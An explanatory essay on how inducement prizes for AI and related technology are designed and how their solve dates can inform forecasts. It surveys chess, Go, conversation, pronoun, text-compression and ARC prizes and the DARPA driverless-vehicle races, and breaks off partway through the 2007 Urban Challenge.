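# Inducement prizes and the speed at which AI reaches capability milestones

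## What an inducement prize is and what its solve date measures

An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever achieves a stated goal. Its sponsor hopes to bring about new work, whereas a Nobel Prize honours work already done. The proceedings of a National Academies workshop, *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), mention two early examples, Florence's competition for the design of its cathedral and the reward Napoleon's government offered for a way to preserve soldiers' food. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs such contests, dates the modern revival of inducement prizes to the 1990s, but finds little firm evidence so far on how much innovation they cause.

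Sponsors have offered inducement prizes for AI since 1980, starting with one for computer chess. Later prizes covered driverless vehicles, film recommendations and olympiad mathematics. A recent one is the ARC Prize, a yearly contest in solving unfamiliar puzzles, whose organisers announced their 2026 results on 4 December. How did the rules on computing power, openness and eligibility shape the winning systems? And does the time taken to reach each goal help forecast when AI will reach others?

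### Paying the first, or paying the best

In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a better way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. Under the terms reproduced in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors*, the first discoverer of a method would receive £10,000 if it was accurate to within one degree of a great circle (sixty geographical miles), £15,000 for forty miles, and £20,000 for thirty. Parliament set no closing date. The money and the goal were fixed and only the time could vary, as Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, said of prizes in Physics Today's *Incentive prizes reinvented to solve problems* (2010).

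The longitude reward and the Ansari X Prize were both first-to-threshold prizes. Diamandis's foundation announced the X Prize in 1996, offering $10 million to the first private team to carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks in the same craft. HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize* adds that a team could replace no more than a tenth of the ship's parts between flights, excluding fuel, and that the offer expired on 1 January 2005. According to the foundation, now called XPRIZE, Mojave Aerospace Ventures won with SpaceShipOne on 4 October 2004, less than three months before the deadline.

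In a fixed-deadline contest, the sponsor sets a date and pays the best entrant on that date. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) describes one such contest, the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge. Each year from 2006 to 2009, small American teams competed to fly a rocket vehicle that took off and landed vertically, as it would have to on the Moon. At the harder of two levels, the best performer could win $1 million and the runner-up $500,000. Entrants also had to meet minimum standards, and the purse rolled over in 2006 and 2007 because nobody met them.

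Some contests award prize money even when no one reaches the goal. The 2010 Diadem Challenge, for software that traces single neurons through stacks of microscope images, set a goal of a twenty-fold speed-up on three of five data sets. Physics Today reported that no finalist reached it, but four teams still shared the $75,000.

First-to-finish prizes and fixed-deadline contests give forecasters different kinds of evidence. SpaceShipOne's win shows roughly when a private team became able to do what the prize required, whereas the Diadem final took place in late summer because the organisers scheduled it then. A fixed-deadline contest always produces a score on a date, which gives one point on a curve. It produces a solve date only if someone also passes a threshold, and the winning method may have been ready months before the event. Challenge Works observes that paying the first to finish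 favours speed, while paying the best by a deadline favours quality and novelty and makes judging harder.

Many AI prizes combine a reward for reaching a fixed score with rewards for the best scores. ARC-AGI-2, one of the ARC Prize's tests, consists of puzzles in which a program must work out a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after the rule is applied. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $150,000 for the first eligible solution to score at least 85 per cent, and another $275,000 in progress prizes for the eight best scores, however low.

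### What the sponsor decides

Sponsors' most visible mistakes are in setting the threshold. Challenge Works and DeepSeer's *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a review for the British government, describes how the physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for a minute electric motor, hoping to prompt new methods of working at tiny scales. An engineer built one the next year with conventional tools. The Rockefeller Foundation set its threshold too high when it offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea or chlamydia that would be 99 per cent accurate and cost under 25 cents. Nobody ever claimed the prize. Setting a threshold high enough to rule out existing methods increases the risk that nobody will win.

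The size of the purse affects who finds the contest worth entering. Kay reports that the X Prize's organisers wanted a sum large enough to interest enthusiasts but too small to attract the traditional aerospace industry. Scaled Composites, which built SpaceShipOne, spent about $30 million to win the $10 million prize. Entrants willing to spend more than the prize usually want something besides the cash, such as a reputation or a foothold in a market, and a winner is likely to have other sources of money.

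A near deadline favours teams that adapt parts they already have, while a distant one, or a prize that rolls over from year to year, leaves room for slower and riskier work. Progress prizes reward the best result so far, usually on condition that the winners publish their methods. They encourage a series of modest improvements and let later entrants start from the last winner's code, so a winning system is often a refinement of earlier ones.

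A private test set consists of problems that entrants never see, so a system can't score well by memorising the answers or by being tuned through trial and error against the scoreboard. For this reason, ARC Prize used two hidden sets in 2025. The live rankings came from a "semi-private" set, and the organisers ran the final scoring once, after the contest closed, on a private one.

A compute cap limits the hardware, running time or money that an entry may use when it is tested, so the winner has to be efficient. ARC Prize valued its 2025 allowance at about $50. Training beforehand falls outside the cap, so a team with a large budget can still spend it there. A cap that size would rule out the run described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), in which the model scored 62.7 per cent on a newer test made of small interactive games, at a cost of $26,000.

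An openness rule requires entrants to share their work publicly. ARC Prize requires them to release their own code under a public-domain licence, such as CC0, and to use other people's components only where the licence allows public sharing. They must publish before they learn their official score, so a team can't see a valuable result and then keep it private. A company whose main asset is a secret model has good reason not to enter, so winners tend to build on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

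Eligibility rules exclude some people and organisations regardless of how good their work is. The Ansari prize required private finance, and the lunar lander contest turned away organisations that depended substantially on federal funds, so NASA could not have won either.

### The Kaggle notebook

Several AI prizes run on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions, in a format that automatically enforces many of these rules. Entrants submit a program rather than a list of answers. The program is a notebook, a file of code that runs from top to bottom, submitted with any model it needs. Kaggle runs the notebook on the hidden problems, using its own computers with no internet access. The program must write out its answers within a time limit, and Kaggle then checks them and shows the entrant a score. On ARC-AGI-2, a program may give two answers for each test grid and earns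 the point if either matches exactly.

Because the machine is offline, an entry cannot call on frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, which usually run on their developers' servers. Everything has to fit on the graphics processors (GPUs) that Kaggle provides. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much work that can take. The 2026 contest allowed four of Nvidia's L4 GPUs for twelve hours on ARC-AGI-2, and one larger card, the RTX PRO 6000, for nine hours on the interactive games. Frieder wanted to use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At the common sixteen bits per parameter, it would fill about 350 gigabytes, but four L4 cards hold 96 in total.

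Frieder therefore removed some of the model's "experts", specialised sub-networks of which only a few are used for any given word, and stored the others at three bits per parameter. Further training that accounted for the compression made up for some of the loss. To save time, a small helper model drafted text ahead of the large one. The resulting system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. An entrant allowed to send the puzzles to a commercial model over the internet would not have needed this compression, and much of the ingenuity in notebook contests goes into fitting models onto the hardware.

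### Four dates for every prize

Since the rules can hold back a winner for reasons unrelated to whether the task is possible, one date per prize is too few. Four are useful:

- the date on which somebody posed the task;
- the date on which the prize opened;
- the unrestricted solve date, when any system first reached the threshold, whatever its computing power or openness;
- the prize solve date, when a system first reached it under the prize's own rules.

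Time-to-solve runs from the opening of the prize to a solve date, and the figure means little until one says which solve date.

The Ansari prize's solve time depends heavily on which start and end dates are used. SpaceShipOne passed 100 kilometres on 21 June 2004, but IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate* noted that it flew without the extra weight that the rules required in place of two passengers. The qualifying pair of flights ended 105 days later, on 4 October. The start date is even less certain. Scientific American's *How the Ansari X Prize Altered the Trajectory of Human Spaceflight* recounts that Diamandis announced the $10 million in May 1996 without having it, and that Anousheh Ansari, a technology millionaire, became involved only in 2002. The prize took almost eight and a half years from the announcement, but less than three from 2002.

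Judges can also affect the solve date. The longitude reward was for a solution "practicable and useful at sea", which left the commissioners wide discretion. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records that the clockmaker John Harrison obtained the second half of his reward in 1773–74, some sixty years after the Act, by applying to King George III. Parliament then rewrote the criteria. The date of Harrison's reward marks the end of a dispute at least as much as the arrival of a technique. Scoring entries numerically on hidden problems leaves less room for such disputes.

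When an AI prize is solved later than the date any system first passes the same threshold, the usual reasons are the prize's compute cap, ban on internet access and openness rule. A large proprietary model may pass the threshold first, and a small open system may pass it later under the prize's conditions. On the same test, the prize cannot be solved before the unrestricted date, because that date covers prize-winning entries too. The length of the gap roughly measures how long a capability takes to become cheap and publicly available.

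The two dates may come from different tests. ARC Prize keeps an open leaderboard without the contest's limits on computing and internet access, but it scores those systems on the semi-private set because the private problems stay on the offline machines. A system close to the threshold could pass on one set and fail on the other. Annual contests also make the solve date less precise. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams cleared 85 per cent under the prize's rules, in results released on 4 December. Submissions had closed on 2 November, so the winning systems were at least a month old when the results came out.

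### Prizes that nobody has won

ARC Prize 2025 opened on 26 March 2025 and closed on 3 November. The best entry scored 24 per cent, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The threshold was 85 per cent, so the contest shows only that the time-to-solve was longer than seven months. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same problem arises when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Nobody knows how long they will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

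Suppose that sponsors have offered five prizes, with these results:

| Prize | Years open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | solved |
| B | 3 | solved |
| C | 5 | solved |
| D | 5 | closed, unsolved |
| E | 6 | still open, unsolved |

The three solved prizes took three years on average, but that figure leaves out D and E, which were not solved, and E has already lasted twice that long. A better summary is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a goal not yet reached will be reached. The simplest estimate divides the number of solutions by the total years during which the prizes were open and could have been won. Here that is three divided by 20, or about 15 per cent a year, which implies an average wait of nearly seven years. Leaving out D and E would give three solutions in nine years, or 33 per cent a year.

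This calculation assumes a constant hazard, but the chance of reaching a goal in AI probably rises from year to year as computers and models improve. It also assumes that prize D closed for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. If the sponsor gave up because the entries were hopeless, the true rate is lower than 15 per cent. Sponsors also do not pick their goals at random. Kay advises them to choose a challenge that is ambitious and "yet still doable", and to test the idea on industry experts beforehand, so a rate estimated from prizes applies at best to goals that informed people already thought were within reach.

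## Prizes for chess, Go, conversation and text compression, from 1980

Between 1980 and 2014, sponsors opened five AI prizes for games and language. The Fredkin Prize was for chess, the Ing Prize for Go, and the Loebner Prize for conversation that could pass as human. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether programs could work out what a pronoun refers to, and the Hutter Prize still pays for compressing text from Wikipedia. Only the Fredkin Prize ended with a winner at its top level.

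| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin: beat the world chess champion | 1950 | 1980 | May 1997 | May 1997 |
| Ing: beat a professional at Go | 1960s | mid-1980s | October 2015 | never; offer ended in 2000 |
| Loebner: typed chat that judges take for a person's | 1950 | 1990 | 2025 | never; last contest in 2019 |
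| Winograd: 90 per cent on pronoun questions | 2011 | 2014 | 2019 | never; only round in 2016 |
| Hutter: shrink a Wikipedia file by another 1 per cent | 2006 | 2006 | moves with each record | eight awards, 2006 to 2024 |

Claude Shannon's paper on programming a computer to play chess and Alan Turing's paper on whether a machine could imitate a person in conversation both appeared in 1950.

### Chess, with no limit on hardware

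In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a prize for computer chess, which Carnegie Mellon University administered. It offered $5,000 for the first program to play at master level, $10,000 for the first at grandmaster level, and $100,000 for the first to beat the world champion.

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won the $5,000 prize with their machine Belle, which earned the US Chess Federation's master title in 1983, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Another page of the same wiki dates the title to 1981.

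Deep Thought, built by a team of Carnegie Mellon students, won the $10,000 Fredkin Intermediate Prize. *AI Magazine*'s notice, *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reports that it tied for second among more than 20 masters in May 1988 and that bugs hurt its play at the U.S. Open in August. In November it tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles in a California tournament. *Time* noted that the machine was less than a year old. To win the prize, it had to perform above 2500 on the federation's rating scale over 25 consecutive games, and it achieved about 2660. The Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* gives the threshold as 2400. The higher figure is more plausible, because a rival Carnegie Mellon machine, Hitech, had reached about 2400 in the same year without winning the prize. Deep Thought met the condition at the end of 1988, but most accounts date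 the prize to 1989, when it was awarded.

Fredkin's rules put no limit on computing power, and chess programs played better with more of it. A program of the period looked at each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth, then scored the final positions with a formula and chose the line that came out best. Pruning let it skip lines that could not change the result, but searching one "ply" (one move by one side) deeper still multiplied the work by about six. Thompson played versions of Belle against each other and found that an extra ply was worth roughly 200 rating points, though the gain shrank at greater depths. The cheapest way to get more speed was to build chips that did nothing but chess. The Computer History Museum describes how Hitech and ChipTest, the forerunner of Deep Thought, moved the search from software into custom hardware.

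Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Thought about 700,000. IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team in 1989, and by 1997 their new machine, Deep Blue, had 480 chess chips attached to a 30-processor supercomputer. It examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, about a thousand times as many as Belle, which was enough to search nearly four plies deeper in the same time.

Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported that Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane would split the money. The prize is very unlikely to have been IBM's reason for taking part, since the company had paid for a supercomputer and years of engineers' time.

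If Fredkin had required an ordinary computer, the goal would have been the same, but it would have been reached more than nine years later, about 26 years after the prize opened instead of 17. Programs on commercially available machines only drew their matches with top players in 2002 and 2003. In late 2006, one running on a desktop computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

### Go, where the offer ran out

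Ing Chang-ki was a Taiwanese industrialist who promoted Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. In the mid-1980s he offered 40 million New Taiwan dollars, well over $1 million, for a program that could beat a young player of professional strength without a handicap. No program had come close when the offer ended in 2000. In the 1990s a professional could give the best programs ten or more free stones at the start and still win.

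Chess-style hardware would not have helped much with Go. A Go player usually has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so looking each extra move ahead takes far more computation. Worse, nobody knew how to write a formula that scored an unfinished Go position, since a stone's value depends on whether its whole group will survive. In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

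In 2006, Go programs began to judge positions by playing many partly random games from them to the end. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought, combined this method with neural networks that learned first from records of human games and then from games against themselves. In October 2015 its program AlphaGo, running on about 1,200 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Google had offered a $1 million prize for that match and gave it to charity.

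Ing's goal was therefore met some 30 years after he set it and 15 years after the prize offer ended. Someone recording the prize in 2000 could have entered only a censored observation, "longer than about fifteen years". That would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the true figure was double that, or that the method that eventually succeeded did not yet exist.

### Conversation, where evasion paid

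In 1990, the American inventor Hugh Loebner pledged $100,000 and a solid gold medal to the first programmer whose program could pass for a person. The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts ran the first contest in 1991. In the usual format, each judge typed to a program and a person at the same time, then said which was which. The gold medal later required sound and images as well as text, and a silver medal with $25,000 was for a program that fooled the judges in text alone. Every year a smaller award went to the program the judges found most human-like, even if it fooled nobody.

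The yearly award was thus a fixed-deadline contest, and entrants worked on what would win it. For many years a judge had only a few minutes with each partner. A program with no grasp of the subject can get through five minutes by answering questions with questions, making jokes, or changing the subject. In 1991 the winning program's announced topic was "whimsical conversation", which made irrelevant replies seem intentional. Robby Garner's Albert One, the winner in 1998 and 1999, combined a large stock of human remarks and replies with several older chat programs, including a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions.

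The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which came second in the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2008, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine so that judges would excuse its bad grammar and ignorance. At a separate event in 2014, a third of the judges took it for a human. A chatbot that seriously tried to answer the judges' questions would probably have done worse, because every honest answer would have given them something to check.

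The organisers later lengthened the conversations, to 25 minutes in 2010, but the winners were still collections of hand-written rules. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had long dismissed the prize as a publicity stunt. Loebner died in 2016, and the last contest took place in 2019, without anyone having won the silver or gold medal.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's test with large language models. Judges again had five minutes to chat with a machine and a person before deciding which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was prompted to play a shy young person immersed in internet culture, but only 36 per cent of the time without that prompt. Goostman's trick of playing a young character still helped, though the model behind it was now a capable one.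 The experiment matches the conditions for Loebner's silver medal quite well, but those for the gold medal not at all.

### Pronouns, and a test that evasion could not pass

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for Turing's test. In one of his examples, a program must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a program cannot get both versions right by noting which noun comes first or which words usually occur together. It needs some knowledge of containers, and it cannot evade the question with a joke or a change of subject. Levesque named the challenge after Terry Winograd, who had used such sentences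 in the 1970s.

In 2014 Nuance, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 for a program that could score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, close to what people manage. The first contest took place at an AI conference in New York in July 2016. Entrants first answered 60 pronoun questions taken from ordinary prose, and needed 90 per cent to reach a second round on Winograd schemas. The best entry, from Quan Liu's team at the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 45 per cent, as some questions had more than two possible answers. The organisers planned another contest for 2018 but cancelled it.

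By the end of 2019, when nobody was offering prize money any more, a program had scored 90.1 per cent on the 273 original schemas. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle started from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had trained to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. They trained it further on some 40,000 new pronoun puzzles that online workers had written.

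This result may not be equivalent to passing the contest, which would have used hidden schemas. The schemas in this test had been public for years, and the web pages in RoBERTa's training text may have contained some of them. Sakaguchi's team also doubted that such scores meant common sense. On their own harder set, which they had filtered to remove accidental clues, their best model scored 79 per cent and people scored 94. Still, a gain from 58 to 90 per cent in three years is too large for leaked questions to be the likely explanation, and later language models did better on the harder set as well.

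### Compressing Wikipedia, with every byte counted

In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia so that it could be restored exactly. He chose compression because it depends on prediction. *tufazip* (He, 2026) explains that a model that gives the next piece of text a probability *p* can store it in about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The total over the whole file is the same quantity that a language model is trained to minimize. In a 2024 message announcing an award, James Bowery, who helps run the prize, joked that its winners had been predicting the next token "many years before predicting the next token was cool".

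In 2020 Hutter moved the contest to a one-gigabyte extract and raised the nominal purse from €50,000 to €500,000. Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor and the archive that it produces, which must unpack itself without other software. The payment is

award = €500,000 × (L − S) / L

where L is the previous record in bytes and S is the new total, the compressor and the archive together. The new record then becomes L, and the fund stays at €500,000. An improvement of less than 1 per cent earns nothing. There is no final threshold and no closing date, so the prize works like a progress prize that never ends.

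Each program entered for the Hutter Prize must run without a graphics processor, using at most 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and is about 49 hours on the committee's reference laptop. The program may not read outside files or use outside information. Before payment, the winner must publish the source code under an open licence, and the public gets at least 30 days to examine the entry. The records below are from the table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

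| Date | Winner | Total size (bytes) | Gain | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *100-megabyte file* | | | | |
| Sept 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Rhatushnyak | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Rhatushnyak | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | €1,614 |
| Nov 2017 | Rhatushnyak | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | €2,085 |
| *One-gigabyte file* | | | | |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
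| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | €5,187 |
| Feb 2024 | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | €6,911 |
| Sept 2024 | Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | €7,950 |

One person won every award on the smaller file, the last after a gap of more than eight years. On the larger file, four people have won in a little over three years. Openness may partly explain the difference. The early winners' code is not public, according to the Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, whereas anyone may adapt the programs of 2021 and 2023. But the prize money had also grown tenfold, and Hutter had made it easier for the first person to win on the larger file. When nobody had beaten the starting record after nearly a year, he began relaxing it by 5,000 bytes a day in January 2021 to make sure that someone eventually would.

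The winners are elaborate versions of one design. Many small predictors each estimate the next bit, mostly from counts of what followed similar text earlier in the file, and a small neural network learns how much weight to give each estimate. The notes to the latest winner, *fx2-cmix*, describe changes such as a new order for the Wikipedia articles and added language processing.

Entrants have kept building on that program in 2026. The notes to *cmix-obias*, a later submission, show how closely its design followed the prize's limits. Its developers made the code 76 per cent faster and used the time saved to run a larger neural network. They also included a pre-trained component with weights of just 23,002 bytes. As of mid-2026, the prize's site still listed eight winners.

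Large language models can't compete on these terms, though they predict text far better. A modest one, with a billion parameters stored at four bits each, takes up 500 megabytes before the compressed text is added, more than four times the record for the entire file. A model trained on Wikipedia would also have already learned from the text it was supposed to compress. The alternative is to start with an untrained network, which needs very little code to describe, and let it learn from the file while compressing it. The unpacking program repeats the same learning, so it never needs the finished weights. According to the Hutter Prize FAQ, transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, have set records on the one-gigabyte file in this way, but too slowly for the contest.

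A benchmark without the prize's limits gives an idea of how much they restrict compression. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) ranks programs on the same gigabyte, with no hardware restrictions and no prize money. Its scores leave out the compressor, so the 2024 prize winner is listed at 110.35 megabytes. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a transformer that learns as it reads, at 107.26. In September tufazip, by He, reached 105.39 with a transformer of 163 million parameters and a 4.33-megabyte set of starting weights. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that tufazip needed two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week. By then, about a dozen hybrid programs could beat its score.

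A week on data-centre hardware thus produced a file only 4.5 per cent smaller than the one a laptop can make in two days. Outside knowledge makes much more difference. In February 2026 a compressor that used a small, already trained language model shrank the older 100-megabyte file to about 11.7 megabytes. The last prize winner on that file needed 15.3, nearly a third more. The lower figure leaves out the size of the model, which the prize would count. The size rule therefore does more than the limit on computing power to keep language models out, because a big model would add more bytes than it saved on a gigabyte of text.

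Bowery has defended the ban on graphics processors as a way to avoid a "hardware lottery", in which ideas win because they happen to suit the available chips. But the ban has also meant that the contest's entries have had little influence on the language models that now dominate prediction.

### Who reached the goals

In Go, pronouns and conversation, the system that reached the goal was built by people who were not working for the prize, using methods with much wider uses. AlphaGo's networks were of a type that had recently transformed image recognition. RoBERTa's makers had trained it to fill in missing words of every kind, and GPT-4.5 was a general assistant. In 2024 a general model also passed the ARC Prize's threshold on its grid puzzles, outside the contest. Deep Blue was an exception because it could only play chess, but a more general method later succeeded there too. In 2017 DeepMind's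 AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest specialised programs.

Part of the reason is that a purse of $25,000 or $100,000 attracts individuals and small university teams, who do best to refine existing tools. Training a large general model costs far more than any of these prizes, so a company will do it only for some other reason. Once it has the model, it can pass the test in an afternoon and has little to gain by entering the contest, if it is still open.

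The Ing, Loebner and Winograd prizes were open for about 46 years in total, up to their last contests, without paying a main award, so the simple estimate of the hazard rate is zero. Yet each of the three goals was reached within three to fifteen years of its prize's last contest. The three prizes were also not independent trials, because each goal depended on large neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. Once those arrived, the goals were reached within a decade of one another, although people had posed them up to sixty years apart. A forecaster who watched only the prize entries would have seen scripts getting slightly better at dodging questions and Go programs that still needed a ten-stone handicap. The evidence that mattered was in image recognition and machine translation, which the Go and conversation prizes did not cover.

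## The DARPA driving challenges, 2004 to 2007

The sponsors of the Go and conversation prizes stopped offering them before anyone could win. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, got quicker results with driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished its first desert race in March 2004, but five finished the second race 19 months later. In November 2007, six drove through a mock town among other traffic. The general public could not pay for a ride in a driverless car until 2020, however.

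| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert: about 130 miles in ten hours | 2000 | 2003 | October 2005 | October 2005 |
| Town: 60 miles in six hours, in traffic | 2006 | 2006 | November 2007 | November 2007 |

The first date in the table marks the act in which Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The two solve dates are the same for each race because DARPA's rules excluded little that would have helped and no driverless vehicle is known to have completed a comparable course earlier. DARPA chose the race days, so a vehicle may have been ready some weeks before it won.

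### The rules in the desert

Vehicles in the desert races had to drive themselves, with nobody aboard and no remote control. DARPA crews followed each vehicle and could stop it by radio. The whole prize, $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005, would go to the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours.

Each team received the exact route on a disc two hours before the start. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the 2005 file, which held 2,935 points with coordinates, a speed limit for each stretch and the width of the corridor the vehicle had to stay in. The vehicles did not have to plan a route, so the race tested whether they could find the road at speed and avoid obstacles on it. DARPA warned entrants that it would place obstacles on the route and that satellite navigation alone would fail.

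The agency's report to Congress, DARPA (2006), lists the other rules. A team's leader had to be a US citizen. Teams could not charge their costs to a government contract, and could use government-funded software or test ranges only if every team had the same access. A vehicle could weigh up to 20 tons and had to fit through an underpass ten feet wide and nine feet high. The rules did not limit onboard computing. Stanley, the eventual winner, carried six computers and used only three to drive.

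### From 7 miles to 132

Fifteen vehicles started in 2004. One crashed into a fence, and another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush. The best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, covered about 7 of the 142 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. In 2005, 23 vehicles started on a 132-mile course, and all but one went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004. Five reached the end, four within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under six hours and 54 minutes, and Sandstorm came second, about 11 minutes slower.

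Little of that progress came from better vehicles. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the course, so the Stanford team, led by Sebastian Thrun, treated the race as a software problem. Their car was a diesel Volkswagen with five laser range finders on the roof, tilted down at slightly different angles. As the car moved, each laser swept a line across the ground ahead, taking 181 distance readings per sweep. The software combined these with an estimate of the car's position and tilt, updated 100 times a second, to place each reading as a point in three dimensions. It then divided the ground into a grid. If two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres, the software marked an obstacle. It marked cells with readings but no such pair as drivable, and cells without readings as unknown.

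This simple version failed whenever the car bounced. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree in the estimated tilt moves a point up or down by about 26 centimetres, enough to turn flat road into a wall. On test data the software marked 12.6 per cent of ground known to be drivable as obstacle. Instruments accurate enough to prevent this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Thrun's team noticed, however, that the error grew with the time between the two readings, because the tilt estimate drifted. They modelled each height difference as a random quantity whose variance was proportional to that time, and had the software mark an obstacle only where

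p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height threshold, and α is a set probability such as 0.05. A height difference between two readings taken almost at the same time probably meant a rock, but the same difference between readings taken further apart could be drift.

The team used data from human driving to tune δ, α and the drift rates automatically. A person drove the car over clear ground only, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. The obstacle labels were often wrong because the side strips were often flat, but the labels took almost no effort to collect. A program then changed one setting at a time and kept each change that improved the match with the labels. Together with the probabilistic test, the tuning cut the rate of false obstacles from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

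Stanley's lasers could find obstacles only out to about 22 metres, which was safe up to 25 miles per hour, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that the car would need to reach 35. It used a camera to see further. The software took a patch of road 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found clear, learned the colours of its pixels, and looked for the same colours further away, often out to 70 metres. It kept relearning as the car drove and could adjust from pavement to grass in under a second. Because a change of colour is often harmless, the camera controlled only the speed. If it found no clear corridor for 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about seven hours and five minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm.

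In the December 2004 test logs, Stanley went about one mile between failures that forced a person to take over. By July 2005 it went 20 miles, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event were free of failures. If failures happen at random, on average once every M miles, the chance of completing 132 miles without one is e^(−132/M). That is practically zero for M = 1, about one in 700 for M = 20, and 73 per cent for M = 418. Most of the improvement in the team's first seven months of testing would therefore not have shown in a race, and the chance of finishing then rose from almost nothing to better than even within about three months. Anyone forecasting from the two race results would have seen a sudden leap, but the teams' logs would have given some warning.

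Stanley needed some luck. Its laser data stalled 17 times, mostly in one early stretch. The stalls filled its map with false obstacles and caused four sharp swerves. One swerve took the car onto the roadside bank, which happened to be drivable.

Thirty-five of the 195 teams that applied in 2005 had also applied the year before. Carnegie Mellon brought back Sandstorm along with a second vehicle, H1ghlander, which came third. The Stanford team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, but practised on the 2004 course. The most influential design to carry over was a spinning unit with 64 lasers that scanned all the way round the vehicle. It was built by Team DAD, from California, whose car covered only 26 miles in 2005 and finished twelfth. Two years later the unit, by then on sale under the name Velodyne, was on the roof of the winning car.

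### Traffic in 2007

DARPA announced the Urban Challenge in April 2006. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles through the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California, in under six hours, merging, parking and taking their turn at junctions. The winner would receive $2 million. As Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported, second place was worth $1 million and third $500,000, and 150 officials with copies of the California Driver Handbook judged the driving. DARPA also relaxed its rule on funding and paid some teams, including Carnegie Mellon's, to develop their vehicles.

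Of 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final on 3 November 2007. According to DARPA's archived account, the finalists received a map of the streets two days in advance and the list of checkpoints five minutes before they set off. Thirty cars with professional drivers joined them on the course. Six vehicles finished. Cornell's and MIT's vehicles bumped sides at low speed in the only collision between entrants.

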